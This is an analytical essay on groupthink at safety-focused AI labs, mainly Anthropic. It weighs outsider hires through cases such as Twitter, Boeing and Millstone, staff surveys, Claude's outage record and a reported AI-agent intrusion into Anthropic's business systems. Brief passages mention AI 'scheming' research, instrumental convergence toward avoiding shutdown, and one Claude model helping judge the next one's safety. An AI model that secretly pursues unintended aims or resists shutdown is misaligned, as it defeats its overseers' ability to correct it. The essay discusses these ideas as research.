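Twitter hired the security expert Peiter Zatko in November 2020, after teenage hackers took over accounts belonging to Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, made him head of security, NPR reported (Dillon 2022). Zatko had been a famous hacker in the 1990s and had since worked on security for the US government and Google.

Zatko later described what he found at Twitter in written answers to senators (*Questions for the Record*, 2022). By his account, the company had known for more than ten years that it could not say where all its user data was stored, how it was protected or who had access to it. It formally measured the problem only after he helped recruit a specialist to lead a new privacy engineering group. From late 2021 he presented the figures at almost every executive meeting. Several executives told him they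 already knew about the problem but would not commit the staff and money needed to fix it.

Parag Agrawal, who had been an engineer at Twitter for ten years, replaced Dorsey in November 2021. In January 2022 Zatko tried to warn the board's risk committee that executives were ignoring security flaws, and Agrawal fired him two weeks later. Zatko said the company immediately scrapped a project examining its employees' informal contacts with government agencies, although the executive team had approved and funded it.

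Twitter, however, said it had dismissed Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance", as Good Morning America reported, and that his public complaints were inaccurate and lacked context. His lawyers replied that he had raised security concerns with executives and the board throughout his time there. Both accounts could be partly true, because an expert can diagnose a problem correctly and still be bad at persuading colleagues to fix it. Twitter's account implies that a technical reputation does not guarantee leadership, while Zatko's implies that a senior title achieves little when other executives control the people who would have to do the work.

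Zatko thought outside pressure worked best when it was continuous. He wrote that one-off fines had little effect on Twitter because executives could treat them as exceptions. He considered other measures more effective, including continuing fines, exclusion from a market and audits by companies that Twitter did not pay. Millstone's owner faced continuous pressure because its reactors stayed closed until the regulator was satisfied.

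Boeing is the standard example of incoming managers making an engineering company less cautious. After Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive, and another McDonnell Douglas executive became chief financial officer. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) says Boeing still valued engineering quality but subjected it to stricter financial discipline. Communications of the ACM and INSEAD Knowledge's *Boeing's Tragedy* both treat the merger as an early cause of Boeing's later troubles, including two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. But the crashes came more than twenty years after the merger, and Phil Condit, the chief executive for the first six of those years, was a Boeing engineer by background. Fortune's *Boeing vs. Boeing* (2000)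 described McDonnell Douglas as historically cautious and conservative, and reported that margins in Boeing's passenger-jet business had more than doubled in a year. A 2003 review of Boeing's ethics found that employees missed the days before the merger but still spoke up about safety, according to a press report quoted in indi.ca's *Boeing’s Culture Crash*. The new managers probably changed what Boeing rewarded, but how much that contributed to the crashes is harder to establish, because Boeing was also under pressure from Airbus and Boeing's regulator relied on the company's own engineers to certify minor changes.

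### Rank, money and the power to stop work

The outsiders in these cases had very different amounts of authority.

| Case | Rank | Budget | Power to stop work | Backing from above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millstone's new managers | Chief executive of the nuclear business, and officers on loan | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Reactors already closed, and restart needed the NRC's consent | Trustees, under a regulator's order |
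| NASA's reviewers | Advisers | No control over safety funding | None | Leaders adopted some advice and left out key parts |
| Uber's safety specialists | Heads of a department and a team | Not public | Employees could request a halt | Management, after a death and outside reviews |
| Zatko at Twitter | Head of security | Some funded projects, but other executives controlled much of the staff he needed | No known veto | The chief executive who hired him left after a year |
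| Boeing's incoming managers | President, later chief executive, and chief financial officer | Control of company finances | Full executive authority | The board |

The outsiders' results may have depended more on what happened when colleagues refused to cooperate than on rank. Rank alone does not explain them, since Zatko attended executive meetings, but it was Bowling, a manager on loan from another utility, who left behind new procedures and a group of trained successors. Millstone's reactors could not produce electricity until the NRC was satisfied, so managers who resisted the newcomers prolonged an expensive shutdown. Twitter's service kept running while its executives postponed repairs. NASA's reviewers similarly had to persuade people to slow down a programme that was still flying.

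An AI lab could put its outsiders in a position more like Millstone's by refusing to release a model until they had approved it. This would resemble the third key proposed for shuttle launches. But even a good reviewer will often block releases by mistake. Suppose a lab prepares 1,000 releases over many years, and ten have a dangerous fault that everyone else has missed. A reviewer who catches 30% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 990 will prevent three dangerous releases and delay about 50 safe ones. Her colleagues will see about 53 delays and may never learn which three were justified. She will not keep her veto for long unless someone above her has accepted the mistaken delays in advance.

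Outsiders also need money and staff. The configuration programme at Millstone needed 600 people, and good judgement could not have replaced them. A security head who has to ask product teams for engineers can be turned down every quarter without anyone openly rejecting her advice. NASA's safety offices had a more direct conflict of interest, because the programmes they checked also funded them.

Authority makes an outsider more effective whether or not her influence is good. If the usual account of Boeing is right, its incoming managers changed the company because they had the authority that Zatko lacked. A lab therefore needs to be more certain of a newcomer's priorities if it gives her control over releases than if it hires her as an adviser. Groupthink among the founding cohort might justify the risk that her priorities are wrong, but it doesn't make that risk any smaller.

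### How far these cases apply

Kenyon, Zatko and Uber's safety specialists were all brought in to add caution to organisations that had not been careful enough. At a safety-focused AI lab, the founding cohort is supposed to be the cautious group. These three cases are therefore better evidence about outsiders' operational skill, which might help AI labs improve security and reduce outages, than about outsiders who do not share the founders' concern about safety. Boeing is the only case in which critics accuse the newcomers of caring less about safety, and the cause is also most disputed there.

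Each case drew public attention because something had gone wrong. Investigators rarely write long reports about companies that hired outsiders before anything went wrong and avoided an accident, or about companies that ignored their outsiders and were lucky. Without those companies for comparison, nobody can calculate how often outsiders help.

The outsiders also arrived alongside other changes. Carroll and Hatakenaka, in *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, attributed Millstone's recovery to a combination of powerful forces, including the regulator's order. The company also spent heavily at the time. Kenyon denied that earlier cost-cutting had caused the decline. He said Millstone's resources had been in line with the rest of the industry, but its leaders had used them badly. If so, money alone might not have rescued the station, but he had an obvious interest in treating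 leadership as decisive.

Some recovery would be likely even if the newcomers did nothing. If an organisation's performance scores in successive years have a correlation of 0.5, and it scores two standard deviations below average this year, it will on average score only one below next year without any reform. This explanation fits Millstone less well, because its decline had lasted for years. However, the NRC would not let a reactor restart until it was satisfied with the improvements, so one cannot tell from the restarts how often a similar effort would fail.

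Hindsight affects the NASA case in particular, because the Board knew that Columbia had been lost when it reviewed years of outside advice. The warnings it found most telling were about independence, communication and cost pressure, rather than forecasts that foam would pierce a wing. A shuttle manager in 2002 could not have known which of her many recommendations would later seem prophetic. Leaders of an AI lab will have the same difficulty with advice from outsiders, since some of it will be wrong and most of it will take time.

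## How uniform opinion is inside safety-focused labs

People who favour hiring outsiders as a remedy for groupthink often assume that safety-focused labs are monocultures, with staff so alike in beliefs or training that they tend to make the same mistakes. Surveys and insiders' accounts can partly test that assumption, mostly at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic ran the largest survey itself. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. One set of questions was about when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees from all departments and 10,980 adults.

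| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| AI cuts suitable tasks to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

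If a share $p$ of a group holds a belief, two randomly chosen members will disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the Nobel-level discovery, that probability is 16% among Anthropic's staff and 48% among US adults. The staff agreed much less about their own jobs. If 55% of them expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work, two randomly chosen colleagues would disagree about that roughly half the time.

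The 91% may overstate the agreement. Anthropic had about 3,000 to 5,300 employees that August, so between 25% and 44% of them responded, and people who are excited about AI may have been more likely to respond. If the company had 4,000 employees and only 70% of non-respondents expected a Nobel-level discovery, the figure for the whole staff would be 77%, still nearly twice the public's.

Newcomers seem to share the belief. At least 69% of Anthropic's staff in August 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. If the same share of respondents were newcomers, about 87% of them agreed, even assuming that all of the 9% who disagreed were newcomers. Hiring thousands of people therefore did little to diversify opinion on this question. The survey cannot show whether the newcomers held the belief when they applied or adopted it at work.

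The survey also covered only part of what the founding cohort believes. According to the Korean summary, the questions covered AI's capabilities, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs, but not the risk of catastrophe. A salesperson and a safety researcher could both expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 but disagree about whether to postpone it. The survey is therefore good evidence that the staff agree about the pace of progress, but almost no evidence about whether they agree on how cautious the company should be.

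### Shared information and groupthink

Anthropic's staff may agree with one another because they have seen the same things. Unlike most Americans, they build and use the most advanced models every day. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public rated today's AI similarly. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that the two groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of the labour market.

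Agreement of this kind is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. For example, ten engineers might each give a 50% chance that a model can carry out a month-long research project alone, and then each watch a demonstration that is twice as likely if the model has the ability as if it does not. If the ten demonstrations were independent, combining them would multiply the odds by $2^{10}=1024$ and raise the probability to 99.9%. If all ten engineers watched the same demonstration, the odds would only double, and the probability would be 67%. The engineers would agree in both cases, but in the second, a flaw in the demonstration would mislead all of them, as well as an outsider who joined the next week and watched the recording.

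In Janis's model, groupthink is a failure to appraise alternatives, so counting opinions cannot reveal it. Two very different labs could produce the same survey result, with 95% of the staff believing that the world is safer if their company stays at the front of the race. At one, a researcher has written out the best case against this belief, the leaders have answered it in detail, and everyone knows what evidence would change the plan, while at the other nobody has raised the subject for two years.

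Telling them apart requires evidence about how people handle objections. A lab could ask employees to write down the best argument against its strategy and have critics of that strategy judge whether the employees understood it. It could compare what people say in meetings with what they say anonymously, since a large gap would suggest that they censor themselves. It could also look for decisions that changed after someone objected. No lab appears to have published such results, so outsiders have to rely on studies of the wider field and on what employees tell reporters.

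### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

People who worry about AI often suspect that people who are unworried have never studied the problem. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), partly supports this suspicion. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe.

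This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry. Equally, people who already worry may seek out the arguments, or sceptics may read one essay, find it unconvincing and never learn the vocabulary. A lab could partly test this by asking its outsider hires how worried they are when they join and again after they have studied the arguments. Even then, if a recruit became more worried, the lab would not know whether the arguments or her colleagues had persuaded her.

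An experiment with better-informed sceptics suggests that ignorance explains only part of the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people from both sides. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading, debating and looking for the questions that best explained their differences, neither side had moved much towards the other.

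The researchers found some evidence that the disagreement was not caused by participants failing to engage seriously or misunderstanding one another. Both sides also expected fairly similar things in the next few years. Resolving one of the best short-term questions the researchers identified was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point by 2030. The two sides differed more about the long run, though their estimates were closer for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

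The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, but it gives a reason not to assume that a firm belief is groupthink. The worried participants heard strong objections from capable people for weeks and kept their views, as did the sceptics. Someone who met either group afterwards would have found it united and hard to persuade, but this would have had little to do with avoiding criticism.

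It also shows what a lab would face if it hired both kinds of people in equal numbers. Averaging 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.0012}{0.9988}}\approx 0.0173,$$

or a probability of about 1.7%. The two methods differ by a factor of six, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. More debate might not help either. The lab would have to decide how much testing to do while its staff continued to disagree, which calls for a rule about who decides.

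Technical expertise does not by itself produce worry, either. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Pew's surveys show a "night and day" gap between an apprehensive American public and much more optimistic AI experts. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described many people who build AI as afraid that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. These are probably different groups of insiders. If so, a safety-focused lab that recruits from the wider AI industry will bring in some people who are more optimistic about AI than the public, and the worry among its early staff came from something more specific than knowing how AI works.

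### Accounts from inside Anthropic

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture and reported in November 2026 that Amodei's essays, memos and talks had established a set of beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious. These include the views that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's development of AI, and that Claude might be conscious. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the article at length.

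A former employee who left in 2026 described another belief, that it is responsible for Anthropic to gain great power because it will use that power well. This resembles one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, taking the group's morality for granted. It is also the belief that most needs an independent check, because it justifies whatever makes the company larger and its staff richer. But the article relied on a tiny fraction of the workforce, and people who leave a company and then talk to reporters may be unusually critical of it.

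The Information published an account of Amodei's leadership that August. Its reporter, Cory Weinberg, spent 42 days on it, according to 新智元's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026). According to a Chinese translation, Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), Amodei seldom takes advice from outside his core circle. Hardly anyone The Information interviewed could name an important influence on him other than his sister Daniela, the five other co-founders and his wife. The article described a bunker mentality that outsiders find hard to understand but that makes employees fiercely loyal.

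Some of its examples are poor evidence of groupthink. Investors complained that they had almost no influence on Amodei, and one fund manager wanted him to stop scaring everybody. A chief executive who ignores such requests may be preventing people with money at stake from making the company less cautious. Brad Carson, who runs a political organisation that Anthropic funds, advised Amodei to donate anonymously, as most donors to such groups do. Amodei insisted on disclosing the gift, which few people would consider a sign of groupthink.

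Other examples are more worrying. Investors said Amodei seemed unwilling to listen even to experienced technology leaders about serious threats to the company, such as its conflict with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's restrictions on its most advanced models. When a director suggested a campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs, Amodei immediately rejected it, saying other companies had done this but the present issue was more existential. Anthropic later ran a World Cup television ad that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. Amodei may have been right about the campaign, but he did little to test his view by refusing so quickly.

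The same reports also contain evidence that opinion is not uniform. 新智元 describes Amodei as approachable on Slack, where he argues with employees bluntly and as a peer. Some recruits who had expected a company of effective altruists were surprised that their colleagues were not all "armchair philosophers", as one person put it, and included ambitious researchers intent on building new models. Ivan Vendrov wrote in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that the company's leaders responded well to criticism. Nolan reported a culture clash in late 2026 between true believers and effective altruists on one side and staff looking forward to the company's stock-market listing on the other.

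These accounts can all be accurate. Employees may argue freely about how to train a model or word a policy while treating a few large premises as settled. A leader can also welcome criticism from colleagues he trusts but dismiss the same point from an investor. If that happens at Anthropic, an outsider such as a hospital engineer has the best chance of being heard after she becomes a trusted colleague, but by then she may have accepted the premises herself.

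### How sorting and secrecy make a lab more uniform

Anthropic's founders were dissenters at OpenAI. The Information reported that in 2018 Amodei pressed for reviews of whether research could be dangerous to publish, at a time when OpenAI was proud of publishing freely. He also proposed requiring governments and companies that wanted access to human-level AI to respect democracy and human rights, but other managers defeated the idea. His safety team, which a former executive compared to a priesthood, feared in 2019, before OpenAI had trained GPT-3, that the model might amount to human-level AI. The team's concerns delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

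When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI lost people who disagreed with its direction, and Anthropic began with people who agreed with one another. Such moves can make every lab more uniform without changing the range of opinion in the industry. Suppose two labs each employ 1,000 people, split evenly on whether commercial pressure is making AI dangerous. If 400 worried employees at one lab swap places with 400 unworried employees at the other, one lab will be 90% worried and the other 10%. The chance that two colleagues disagree falls from 50% to 18% at both labs, though nobody has changed their mind. Hiring outsiders could restore some of the variety, but so could hiring someone who stayed at OpenAI and thought the founders were wrong to leave.

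Precautions against theft and leaks can also limit dissent, because fewer people see a lab's most sensitive work and can object to it. At OpenAI, Amodei's teams made many of their code repositories and message channels private, which strained relations with people outside the group. Janis warned about this kind of insulation. An outsider who tightens access controls could therefore improve security but leave fewer people able to notice a bad decision. The lab can reduce this risk by giving a few sceptics access to everything.

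### The community around the labs

The labs recruit from a community whose members tend to agree with one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who share funders, friends and sometimes homes, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. People move easily between these organisations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after almost seven years at the funder, he would help design Claude's character.

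Insularity has practical advantages. One researcher told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger, and another said that even a fast conference takes three months to publish a paper, which feels like three years in this field. But insularity also keeps critics away. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not submitting to mainstream venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, kept reinventing existing methods. Those specialists know the relevant literature, so this is a clear case where outsiders to the safety community could catch errors, though many of them have spent their careers in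 AI.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious possibility, that shared beliefs distort how safety researchers read their results. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, with efforts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some researchers who hoped that chimpanzees could use language relied on striking anecdotes and saw sentences where the animals were often copying their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming comes mostly from a small, close-knit group who already expect very powerful AI soon, and who may therefore read too much into a model's apparent misbehaviour. Careless experiments would not show that the danger is absent, and they took it seriously and wanted better methods for studying it.

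If they are right, the founding cohort may be biased towards seeing too much danger. People inside companies also face pressure in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. The two biases might partly cancel, as in the worked example where insiders and outsiders leaned opposite ways. But they might also affect different decisions, so a lab could exaggerate the risk in its research papers and still understate it when a release is due.

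The safety community also quarrels, and some of Anthropic's severest critics are people who worry about AI more than its leaders do. Nolan described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He argued that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks its methods can solve the problems, hard as they are, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are far harder than those methods can handle. His argument challenges a premise the whole company depends on. An engineer who had never thought about AI risk would be unlikely to make it, although she might be better at finding the operational faults that Mowshowitz also mentions. A lab that wanted to examine its strategy could learn more from its worried critics than from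 many of its outsider hires.

### When everyone consults the same AI model

Even a lab with a varied staff can develop a shared blind spot if everyone asks the same AI model for advice. Z Finance reports that Anthropic's employees rely heavily on Claude when they make decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. People cannot closely check all the work AI produces. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write.

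The earlier model of correlated errors can include this habit. Suppose that each person's final estimate gives a weight $w$ to the AI model's answer and $1-w$ to her own judgement. Let $V$ be the variance of the group's average error when people rely on themselves, and $A$ the variance of the AI model's error. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the group's final estimate is

$$(1-w)^2V + w^2A.$$

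In the earlier example, replacing three of ten insiders with outsiders cut $V$ from 0.64 to 0.406, a reduction of 0.234. If everyone gives the AI model half the weight, the reduction is only a quarter as large, and at a weight of 80% it is only 4% as large. The second term, $w^2A$, stays the same whoever the lab hires.

Relying on the AI model may still be sensible. With $A$ at 0.2, giving it 80% of the weight would cut the insiders' variance from 0.64 to about 0.15, a much larger improvement than the three outsiders achieved. But about five-sixths of the remaining error would come from the AI model, and everyone would share it, so although the group would be right more often, fewer people would be able to notice when it was wrong.

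Studies outside the labs have found both kinds of convergence that this argument requires. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who could use story ideas from an AI model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Consulting several AI models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Neither study looked at safety decisions, and the AI models in both are now old.

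At Anthropic, staff and Claude may also make related errors, because the company trains Claude on principles that its own people wrote. Any assumption that the founding cohort passed on to Claude could then reach a newcomer each time she asks it a question. In March's model, recruits who quickly adopted an organisation's beliefs lost what they alone knew, and an assistant that answers every question on the first day could speed up that adoption considerably. The risk is greatest when a team uses Claude to help judge whether the next Claude model is safe.

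A lab can keep some of the benefit of a varied staff by having people write down their own judgement before they consult the AI model. For a release decision, the lab might ask the hospital engineer to list what could go wrong before she sees Claude's list, and then compare the two. The comparison would also show how often she finds something that Claude missed.

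## Reliability and security after labs hired from mature industries

The claim that outsiders bring operational skill is easier to check than the claims about judgement and caution, because AI labs publish records of their outages. Anthropic is the clearest test case. It had a series of faults in August and September 2025, and that October it put an executive from the payments company Stripe in charge of most of its engineering. If experience from mature industries transfers quickly, Claude should have become more reliable soon after the hire.

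Engineers measure reliability as availability, the share of time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with availability $A$ is down for

$$8760\,(1-A)$$

hours a year. At 99%, that is about 88 hours, or more than three and a half days. At 99.9%, it is just under nine hours. The three largest cloud providers averaged about 99.97% in 2024, or roughly two and a half hours of downtime, according to Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*, published in October 2025. Over the year before that article, Anthropic and OpenAI had both struggled to stay above 99%.

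### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Much of Anthropic's trouble in 2025 was that Claude kept responding but some of its answers got worse, which availability figures do not measure. Anthropic eventually found three bugs, and its incident report *Model output quality* (2025) gives dates for two of them. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and a larger share from 29 August. The other affected several models from 26 August to 5 September. According to The Decoder, the three bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

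Anthropic denied that it had weakened Claude to cope with demand, and it published a post-mortem on what went wrong. The developer Simon Willison quoted its explanation that the company's own tests had missed what users were noticing because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. The company thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the bugs.

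Bugs that affect few requests are hard to detect by testing. Suppose Claude passes 90% of test questions, and a bug halves the pass rate on 1% of them. The overall pass rate falls only to 89.55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with a conventional statistical test, engineers would need to run about 71,000 questions on the old version and as many on the new one. If the bug affected 10% of questions, about 830 on each version would be enough. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, told Runtime that many of the tests had been designed for use during training and could take hours to run, which made them expensive to repeat all day.

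An engineer from a payments company would know that the usual way to catch a bad change is to release it to a small share of customers first and compare their results with everyone else's. The comparison is easy with payments because the company can check whether the right amount arrived. It can be hard to tell whether an AI model's answers have become slightly worse. The method is still useful at a lab, but the lab first has to invent a fast measure of quality, which takes people who understand the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that Anthropic was changing its internal processes to prevent similar bugs.

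### A technology chief from Stripe

The new executive, Rahul Patil, had been Stripe's chief technology officer and had earlier held senior engineering posts at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic gave him the same title and responsibility for product, compute, infrastructure, inference (running trained models for users), data science and security. His predecessor, the co-founder Sam McCandlish, became chief architect. He kept charge of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and took on research productivity and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore put an outsider in charge of running and protecting its systems, while a co-founder continued to lead the training of new models. Patil also had direct control of the engineers he needed, which Peiter Zatko said he lacked at Twitter.

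Patil seems to count as an outsider, since the announcement mentions no earlier work on AI risk. But he was not the first experienced engineer to arrive. Underwood, who came from Google's site reliability teams, which many engineers regard as the best in the industry, was already at Anthropic when it published its post-mortem. He had left by March 2026. Anthropic employed engineers like these both before and after October 2025, so a comparison of Claude's record in the two periods is little evidence of how a lab would do without them.

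### Uptime after the appointment

Claude was hardly more reliable six months later. Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which called this substandard for business software. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that the availability of its chat service, claude.ai, had fallen below 99%. The figures improved over the summer, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found them slightly higher again in September.

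| 90 days to | claude.ai | Claude API | API downtime | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late April 2026 | no figure | 99.05% | about 20 hours | Uptime Institute |
| 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 18 hours | Anthropic |
| 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 12 hours | Anthropic |
| 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 11 hours | Notebookcheck |

Claude.ai was down for about 25 hours in the period ending in June and about 14 hours in the period ending in late August. These periods overlap by only about two weeks, so the two measurements are nearly separate.

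IsDown, a company that tracks outages, counted 20 incidents at Anthropic in December 2025 and 55 in February 2026. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which uses a different method, lists 49 for April, 54 for July, 26 for August, 13 for September and 13 for October up to about the 25th.

Pingoru also adds up the hours in which any incident was open. These rose from 38 in August to 112 in September and 165 in the first 25 days of October. Two long but fairly minor faults explain most of this apparent relapse. According to Pingoru's incident log, a Windows update that broke one feature of a Claude product accounts for about 99 of September's hours, and trouble with a page that shows customers their usage accounts for about 149 of October's.

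Serious faults continued into November, although less often than in the spring. Anthropic's status page lists problems on eight of the first nine days of June and on six of the fourteen days from 3 to 16 November. A disruption on 13 November affected most of its services for more than two hours. On 23 November, errors across all the main Claude models lasted for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes an outage of the same length on 28 April, when people could not reach the chat service at all.

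The timing is consistent with Patil having made a difference. A new technology chief has to hire people and replace old systems before outages fall, and that could easily take nine months. But OpenAI's record weakens the case. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July and 19 for August, a fall of 47%, while Anthropic's count fell by 52%. Patil cannot have caused OpenAI's improvement, and both companies may have benefited from lower demand in August or from chips they had added.

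Industry-wide demand does not explain Anthropic's winter increase, though. Between December and February, IsDown's count nearly tripled for Anthropic but barely changed for OpenAI, rising from 22 to 23. OpenAI's API was also much more reliable in September, with 99.94% availability, or a little over an hour of downtime in 90 days. Each company calculates its own availability figures, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Anthropic still had faults that a close rival had learned to avoid.

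### Demand, chips and familiar mistakes

Anthropic's growth is probably the best alternative explanation for the outages that followed Patil's arrival. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites company statements that annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. If usage grew as fast as revenue and new computing capacity takes three months to bring into service, a manager who planned in February for demand to double could have served only about 60% of demand in May. Doubling would be a bold forecast at a bank, so long experience of steady growth might make a manager's planning worse. Venkat Venkataramani, a vice president at OpenAI, also told Runtime that the rate of growth was the biggest challenge, more than the overall scale.

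In March, Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* also blamed a surge in demand, partly from Anthropic's coding product and partly from publicity about its dispute with the Pentagon. Good engineering can't fully make up for a lack of chips. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said a company short of chips must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps costlier capacity. Buying far ahead of demand is also risky. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's commitments would squeeze its margins if customers left.

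New chips might also explain the summer's recovery. PitchBook (2026) described a deal with SpaceX for more than 220,000 graphics processors at $1.25 billion a month. If the chips relieved an overloaded service, Patil's experience may have helped put them to use, but a less experienced technology chief might have done nearly as well with them.

Some failures are new to everyone, including engineers hired from mature industries. Graphics processors have less built-in error correction than ordinary servers, and engineers have to arrange them in large, specialised groups. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If it offers six models on all three, it has 18 combinations to maintain, and a bug may appear in only one of them.

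Yet a bank engineer would recognise many of Anthropic's recorded faults. In March 2026 a database slowed down after routine maintenance and stopped people from signing in. In August an invalid certificate made the status page unreachable, and in October an error cut off organisations by treating them as if they had reached their spending limits. Change control and routine checks exist to prevent such faults. The faults support the view that labs can learn from mature industries, but they also show that hiring a senior person from one does not put these routines in place within a year.

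Underwood applied a more generous standard, arguing that maintaining even minimum availability during such growth was an achievement. He had an interest in saying so, but he may be right. Nobody knows how many outages Anthropic would have had if McCandlish had stayed in the job.

### Security leaders and the Cathedral intrusion

The labs have also recruited their security leaders from established companies, although mostly within the technology industry. Jason Clinton moved from Google to run security at Anthropic in 2023, and Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI in 2024 from Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers. John Flynn led security at Uber before taking the same job at Google DeepMind. The contribution of such hires is hard to measure because no leading lab has tried to do without them.

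An incident in October 2026 tested Anthropic's defences a year after Patil took responsibility for them. Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used but had not written, and reached salary records and internal messages.

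According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that nobody had reached its source code, its customers' conversations or its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward program for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access that day.

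Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral was selling security, and Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, noted its links to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort once led by Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But they agreed on the main facts and disagreed mostly about how much those facts mattered.

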